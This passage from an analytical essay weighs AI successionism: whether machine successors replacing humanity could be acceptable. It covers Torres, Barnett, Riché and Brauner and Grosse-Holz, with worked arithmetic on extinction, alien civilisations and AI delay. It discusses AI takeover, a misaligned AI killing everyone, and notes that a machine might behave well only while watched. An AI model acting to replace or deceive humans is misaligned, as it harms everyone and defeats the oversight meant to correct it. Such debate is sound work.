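Torres also claims, more broadly, that the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley is "pro-extinctionist" and that the real dispute there is about which kind of replacement is best. Torres argues that influential people want to create or become posthumans, who would have no reason to keep ordinary people because ordinary people would be useless to them and use up resources. Torres therefore considers it totally implausible that the two groups could coexist for long.

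The people Torres describes would not put it that way. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them." The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* finds this hard to reconcile with his earlier statements, including one that he would love to have his brain uploaded. But in 2017 Altman presented merging with machines as the alternative to fading away. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never publicly say that our species should die out. According to The Nation, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of Torres's examples, has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligence. Yet he now argues that nobody should build it, because it would kill everyone.

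Torres may be right that people who want a posthuman future haven't thought enough about what would happen to everyone else. But calling them pro-extinctionists makes it sound as if they aim for human extinction, when Torres is predicting it as a result of their plans.

Reports on how common successionism is in the AI industry don't agree either. Vox says that it isn't a fringe view and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to Faggella's symposium. But Faggella told a dissenting speaker that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Teslo (2026) wrote *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco, having found few people who welcomed extinction and many who expected a "handover", in which people survive but AI decides where civilisation goes. Teslo's main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let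 a fully aligned AI choose a direction "for itself and for humanity."

Some of the worry comes from inside the industry. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, describes a common but mostly unspoken expectation that human primacy will end because companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. The essay gives its author's views, not the company's. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun finds it troubling that prominent people in AI can't even agree that humans should stay in control.

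### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the people who would be replaced haven't agreed to it. Teslo likewise objects that a handover would bind most of humanity without asking them. A successionist could reply that nobody consents to the generation that follows them, or to inventions that change their lives. But a new generation doesn't normally drive out the old one, and it leaves later people free to change course.

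Shiller avoids the objection by ruling out force, but that makes his conclusion nearly impossible to carry out. If 99.9% of today's 8.3 billion people chose artificial children, more than eight million would still want natural ones, and their children probably would too. A voluntary programme could make the human population much smaller, but extinction would require almost perfect agreement for generations.

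A second difficulty is that nobody can verify that a successor is conscious or good. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create real minds, and Faggella's proposal depends on recognising a worthy one. The evidence on consciousness can't yet support the assumption or the proposal, and a machine might behave well only while people were watching. Sutton's comparison with children also fails here, because children have brains like ours and grew from our bodies, which gives us excellent reasons to think that they feel things.

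This affects even someone who prefers machines only to an empty world. If people are worth 10, good machines 6 and an empty world zero, as before, and people have a 20% chance of dying out whatever anyone does, the expected value without successors is 8. If good machines were certain to take over after an extinction, building them would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of extinction to almost 50%. With only a 10% chance that the machines would be good, and bad ones worth zero, the limit would fall to about 21%. If bad machines did enough harm, building successors would be a mistake even if it added no risk of extinction. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest preference for machines over nothing could lead people to take enormous risks if they were too confident about what they were building.

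Extinction also can't be undone, unless the machines later rebuilt people. As a reader of Barnett's essay pointed out, people who wait can still hand control to machines later. Spending 10,000 years studying the question would put only 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, which weakens the usual objection that waiting wastes the universe. A stronger objection is that people might die out first. If the risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of it happening within those 10,000 years would be 63%. That is a reason to prepare machine successors for an emergency, but not to replace people while they are still here.

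Coexistence might make the choice unnecessary. Torres doubts it would work because people would use up resources, but the amount would be tiny for a civilisation that can leave the Earth. The machines would still have to care about people at least slightly, or keep a promise to them, and competing machines might do neither. But Shiller's plan needs machines that are "deeply caring" and "respectful", and if we could build those, it is hard to see why they would need us to disappear.

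Successionists sometimes reply that the wish to survive is a prejudice. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Samuel answers in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. Samuel seems to deny that there is any impartial point of view, but rejecting the charge of prejudice doesn't require going that far. A family can decline to give up its home to a happier family without believing that the happier family matters less. Wanting to go on existing is different from saying that machines' suffering doesn't count because they aren't human, which would be prejudice.

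There is also a psychological explanation for successionism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and that people will be drawn to ideologies that make our replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well explain why the view spreads, but it doesn't show that the view is false, just as a fear of death among Shiller's critics wouldn't show that they are wrong.

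### What the public thinks

Torres asserts that about 8.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want digital beings to take over. This can't be literally true, since much of the article is about people who do.

Outright support for replacement seems uncommon among prominent people who discuss AI. *Why They Disagree* analyses guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026, and finds 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The optimists mostly argued that people would survive. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others that AI won't have the drives that would lead it to harm us. The hope that AI will carry something of Earth's life into space comes up, but it isn't among the main optimistic arguments. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about forecasts or causes, and only 11% were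 about values. The podcast's guests aren't a sample of the public.

Surveys have asked the public about related questions. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, found in 2023 that 63% of US adults supported a ban on AI smarter than people and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. A worthy successor would have to be both smarter than people and sentient. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, 64% of US adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. These answers suggest that most Americans would reject replacement, but people who oppose building such machines out of fear might still prefer them to an empty universe.

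In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity and one that killed everyone. Only about a quarter thought that the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between the smaller catastrophe and none. That share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers added that humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, if it survived. Many people evidently care about the future that extinction would prevent, once someone describes it to them. A useful follow-up would test a version in which everyone dies and machines have that future instead.

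## How does the prospect of machine successors change what matters now?

If extinction is bad partly because of the future it prevents, its cause matters. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing on Earth able to build a spacecraft, and the galaxies within reach would go unused unless another civilization reached them. A self-sufficient AI that killed everyone would still be running afterwards and might use those galaxies. Both disasters would kill the same 8.3 billion people, so anyone who compares them has to decide how much the aftermath counts.

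Some people would say that an AI that wiped out humanity but survived hadn't caused an extinction. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, held a debate on whether it is better to reduce the risk of "our extinction" or to improve the future in which we survive. The organisers defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, invited philosophers and readers to debate the question in writing. One participant put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because an AI that caused a catastrophe would almost certainly survive it. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally, and put the risk at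 about 90% unless a moratorium on superintelligence came into force. Their estimates differ partly because of how extinction is defined and partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### A catastrophe of replacement

Longtermists think that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. Many of them want AI development to slow down, citing Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that this reasoning applies much better to an asteroid than to AI, because AIs that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and settle the galaxies. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would kill billions of people, which is terrible, but the loss would be far smaller than the $10^{23}$ or more lives that Bostrom had in mind.

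If the stakes are the lives of people now alive, the benefits AI could bring them have to be weighed against the risk. An AI capable of killing everyone could presumably also cure many diseases. Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die waiting for better medicine.

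That figure looks high. About 62 million people die each year, so even if AI would otherwise have ended death, a ten-year delay would lead to roughly 650 million deaths. The delay would save an expected 83 million people, one percentage point of 8.3 billion, so he would still be right to refuse it. But if AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to 65 million deaths, fewer than the expected 83 million it would prevent. Charlie Guthmann, a reader who replied to the essay, gives a reason to expect less from better medicine, which is that people already smoke and drink despite knowing they shouldn't.

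Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the very long run. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, so a claim about the effects of an AI policy over billions of years isn't credible. Even if the machines had no consciousness, which he doubts, supporters of delay would have to show that it would put the future permanently on a better course, not just postpone a handover that was coming anyway.

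A reader who posts as Denkenberger answered that the long-term stakes disappear only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people, to within one part in a billion. Barnett objected that preventing a takeover might just extend human control of the Earth for a while, which is nothing on an astronomical timescale. Denkenberger replied that even a tiny chance of permanent control would be enough. Say that $10^{23}$ lives are at stake, the two futures differ in value by 1%, and preventing a takeover has one chance in a billion of making a permanent difference. The expected gain is

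$$10^{23}\times0.01\times10^{-9}=10^{12}$$

lives, or about 120 times the number of people alive today.

The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument applies to anything with a one-in-a-billion chance of permanently changing the future. Someone who thinks machines would do slightly better than people gets the same number with a minus sign. So Denkenberger's reply shows that the long-term effects could be enormous, but not whether they would be good or bad.

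Barnett's argument depends on a long-term forecast too, since extinction by AI is a local disaster only if the AIs go on to build a civilisation. Dylan Richardson, another reader, offered a "random guess" of 50% that AIs would have only brief mental episodes that end with each task. A more practical problem, which Tremlett raised in the comments, is that somebody might use AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone before machines are self-sufficient. The aftermath would then look like the asteroid's.

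### Who else might come

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if people died out, something other than AI might replace them. Another species might eventually build a technological civilisation on Earth, or extraterrestrials might settle the region that people would have reached. They expect the values we would hold on reflection to depend partly on human culture and brains. If so, our descendants are more likely to share those values than any replacement is.

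Let $H$ be the value of a future in which people's descendants settle space, $A$ the value of one in which somebody else does, and $r$ the chance that somebody else does if people die out. Preventing extinction is then worth

$$H-rA$$

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a pessimist called Ana, who expects human expansion to do more harm than good, and an optimist called Chris. To use invented numbers, suppose Ana thinks that $H$ is −10 and that $A$, the value of expansion by others, is even worse at −15. Chris thinks that $H$ is 10 and $A$ is 4. If nobody else would ever come, preventing extinction is worth −10 to Ana and 10 to Chris, and someone who gave their views equal weight would be indifferent. If $r$ is 50%, prevention is worth −2.5 to Ana and 8 to Chris, and the person who weighs their views equally would favour it, valuing it at 2.75. Ana's estimate changes much more than Chris's because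 she thinks expansion by others would be so bad.

The value of $r$ depends on what killed everyone. It might be low after an asteroid impact, but it would be close to one after a takeover by a self-sufficient AI. If $r$ is one, preventing the takeover is worth 5 to Ana, even though she would prefer an empty universe to one full of people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude that even people very worried about suffering have reason to prevent extinction by misaligned AI. Someone who expects unaligned AIs to have goals at least as good as ours would reject Ana's ranking, and therefore this conclusion.

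They also count a benefit that doesn't depend on who succeeds humanity. Work against pandemics and nuclear war prevents many disasters that wouldn't cause extinction but might leave the survivors with worse values and less cooperation. They roughly estimate that preventing those disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction.

### The existence neutrality hypothesis

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, goes further and asks whether the universe would lose much if nothing from Earth ever left it. The hypothesis has two parts. "Civ-saturation" means other civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources ours would have used. "Civ-similarity" means they would get about as much value out of each unit of those resources. If both are true, it matters little whether Earth produces a spacefaring civilisation, and much more how good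 any such civilisation is.

Riché's best estimate is that other civilisations would take 84% of our share. It comes from simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022, in which life must pass through a series of slow steps and the resulting civilisations take everything they can reach. Riché measured the areas on one of Cook's graphs and found that about 16% of our resources would go unused without us. The conservative estimate, 64%, comes from a 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden, in which 36% would go unused.

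Both figures rely on evidential decision theory, under which the best action is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, given everything the choice is evidence for. Under causal decision theory, the best action is instead the one that will bring about the best results. The difference matters if the universe is so big that it contains exact copies of you, too far away for you to affect. A copy has the same brain and the same information, so it will decide as you do. Because your choice is evidence of what all your copies are choosing, you should count their results along with yours under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory.

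A crowded universe contains more planets like the Earth, and so more copies of you. The evidential theory therefore gives crowded universes more weight. Here is an invented example with two equally likely possibilities:

- In the empty universe, our civilisation is the only one. It gets 100 units of resources, and all of them would go unused without it.
- In the crowded universe, there are 100 exact copies of our civilisation, and each gets 10 units. If one disappeared, others would take 90% of its share.

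The causal theory weighs these by what a single civilisation controls, 100 units against 10. On average, others would recover

$$\frac{100\times0+10\times0.9}{110}\approx8\%$$

The evidential theory weighs them by what all the copies control, 100 units against 1,000:

$$\frac{100\times0+1000\times0.9}{1100}\approx82\%$$

The aliens are the same in both lines. In the real models, Riché finds that causal decision theory without copies gives at most 1% using Finnveden's figures and at most 50% using Cook's.

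A causal decision theorist could recover the higher figures by accepting the self-indication assumption, which is also disputed. It says that you are more likely to be in a universe with more observers in your situation. Riché suggests that people who can't decide between the two decision theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because much more is at stake if your choice is correlated with those of countless copies of you. But higher stakes don't make a theory more believable, and the same reasoning would favor any theory that implied high enough stakes.

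The support for civ-similarity is much weaker. Riché starts from the mediocrity principle, which says that we should assume we are typical if we know of nothing that sets us apart. The beings who shape a spacefaring civilisation would also have come through a long series of contests between planets, species, regions, governments, companies and finally individuals, and similar contests might favour similar winners. Riché guesses that other civilisations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit as ours, and gives an 80% chance that the true ratio is between 25% and 200%.

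### Would machines be better than silence?

These estimates make it possible to compare machine expansion with nothing leaving the Earth at all. Let $s$ be the share of our resources that others would use if Earth stayed silent, and $v$ the value they would get from each unit. Suppose our machines would use everything, at a value of $u$ per unit. Machine expansion is better than silence only if

$$u>sv$$

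The table sets the value of a unit at 1 when people's descendants or other civilisations use it ($v=1$), and assumes it is worth a quarter as much when our machines do.

| What happens after today | Nobody else would come ($s=0$) | Others would take most of it ($s=0.84$) |
|---|---|---|
| People survive and their descendants expand | 1 | 1 |
| People die out and machines expand | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People die out and nothing leaves the Earth | 0 | 0.84 |

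In an otherwise empty universe (the first column), machines only have to be slightly better than nothing. In a crowded one (the second column), they have to be at least 84% as good as the civilisations they would shut out, so machines that only just meet the first standard would be a serious loss.

On the same numbers, the long-term loss from a plague that killed everyone would depend on whether machines could already look after themselves. If they couldn't, no civilization from Earth would spread into space, and the loss would be 1 in the empty universe but only 0.16 in the crowded one. If they were self-sufficient and ready to expand, the loss would be 0.75 in both. Self-sufficient machines would therefore reduce the loss from human extinction by a quarter in an empty universe, but make it nearly five times as large in a crowded one.

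But setting $v$ at 1 is generous to the aliens, who also have to solve the alignment problem. Some will presumably fail. If half the other civilisations end up with good values and the rest produce nothing worthwhile, $v$ is 0.5 and our machines need only beat 0.42. If most aliens cause suffering, $v$ is negative, and even somewhat harmful machines from Earth could be better.

Riché told a reader that this doesn't make a misaligned AI equivalent to a random alien civilisation. The aliens might still get alignment right, whereas the misaligned AI has already failed, so releasing it would be strongly negative. The distinction is sensible, at least for an AI that seized control. Machines that outlived people because of a plague wouldn't have failed in the same way, and their values might be better than the average alien's.

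Both values of $s$ are hard to defend. The 84% depends on a disputed decision theory and on models of how life begins that are based on one known example. We may well be alone. Riché also allows for stars burning out before anyone else reaches them, which lowers the figure to about 79%. An astrobiologist who commented on the series thought there were too many unknowns about life and sentience for such a number to guide large donations. Another reader replied that deep uncertainty isn't a reason to treat aliens as irrelevant. The uncertainty might mean that nobody can say whether preventing extinction is good or bad for total welfare.

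Setting $s$ to zero is just as bold, because it assumes that nobody else will ever arrive. Even with no aliens in reach, a plague that killed only people would leave perhaps a billion years for another intelligent species to evolve on Earth. If such a species had a 30% chance of evolving, and would reach everything we would have reached, $s$ would be 0.3. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen doubted that evolution would produce anything like human culture twice. He therefore thought that an engineered pandemic might be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end for good.

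A reader also asked Riché how civ-similarity could be true if people can make their own future better or worse. If our civilisation is worth $V$ now and hard work could raise that to $V^+$, which value should we expect from aliens? Riché answered that this isn't a big problem as long as the difference is under 1%. That may be true of what one person can achieve, but if all of humanity couldn't change the value of its future by even 1%, there would be little point in trying to align AI.

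### What each view recommends

Riché uses a simple model to compare several kinds of work. In its optimistic version, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AI always reaches space, while a misaligned one gets there half the time and produces nothing of value. The figures below follow from the model's formulas. Each shows how much good the same small change in the relevant probability would do, ignoring how hard that change would be to make.

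| Work | If others would use nothing | If others would recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction, whatever values survive | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keeping misaligned AI from leaving the Earth | 0 | 0.50 |
| Making good values more likely in whatever expands | 1 | 1 |

(The 75% is 84% multiplied by 90%, a slightly more cautious guess about the aliens' efficiency.)

Improving the values of machines that might outlast us does well in both columns because the benefit of raising $u$ doesn't depend on what would happen if the machines stayed at home. MacAskill argued at Tremlett's symposium that this work is extraordinarily neglected. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Yet almost nobody takes even a passing interest in whether a misaligned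 AI that kills everyone produces a somewhat better future afterwards. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for uses such as road safety applies to extinction, but his point about neglect doesn't depend on it.

It is less clear that the work would succeed. Finnveden has pointed out that if an AI overthrows its makers, they evidently didn't control its values, so any attempt to make it kinder probably failed too. This is less of a problem if a plague kills people and leaves the machines behind. Mogensen worried that extinction is permanent, whereas a change in values may fade unless something locks it in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

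The most unusual proposal is to keep misaligned AI on Earth. Riché suggests training early AI systems to want to stay out of space, then removing that preference if they prove willing to accept correction. This would protect resources that others might use well if the universe is crowded, but in an empty universe it would help only if the machines would do more harm than good. The restriction would also have to work on every system that could build a rocket. If a plague killed everyone before the restriction was removed, it might hold back decent successors and leave the galaxies unused.

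By the same reasoning, work that stops weak, misaligned AIs from killing everyone could be harmful if those AIs would then have died out, leaving space to aliens, while stronger misaligned AIs built later would spread. Riché mentions this possibility for some safety research but thinks it unlikely. This reasoning also leaves out people alive today. Regardless of what aliens do, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 83 million of them.

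That is one reason why preventing extinction remains worthwhile on nearly every view. If the existence neutrality hypothesis is 75% right, the long-term value of preventing extinction falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, which is still enormous if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that reducing extinction risks other than AI is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They expect its value to be closer to neutral, and very uncertain, for people who give overriding weight to suffering.

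Keeping decisions about space reversible appeals to anyone who expects later generations to know more, since little is lost by waiting and nobody can recall a self-copying probe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn against expecting too much from this, because only wise and well-coordinated descendants would turn back from a harmful expansion, and they would probably have expanded decently to begin with. In their model, the value of the future could plausibly range from −0.9 to 0.9, and the option to stay home was worth only 0.07. A misaligned AI would not use the option at all. These limits strengthen the case for a treaty before the first launches.

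The remaining view is that present decisions should leave out the far future. Barnett thinks this view supports faster AI development, because technologies such as aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through widespread use. One reader suggested speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing general-purpose ones. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for medicine and the economy, and that the same qualities make them both useful and risky.

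But someone who ignores the far future could still favour delaying AI, depending on the risk to people alive today. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, guesses that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. Removing that risk would save an expected 830 lives, about as many as die in seven minutes. If AI could end death, even an hour's delay would therefore lose more lives than it saved. If the chance of extinction this century is 90%, as Colbourn estimates, removing the risk would save an expected 7.5 billion lives, which would justify a delay of more than a hundred years.
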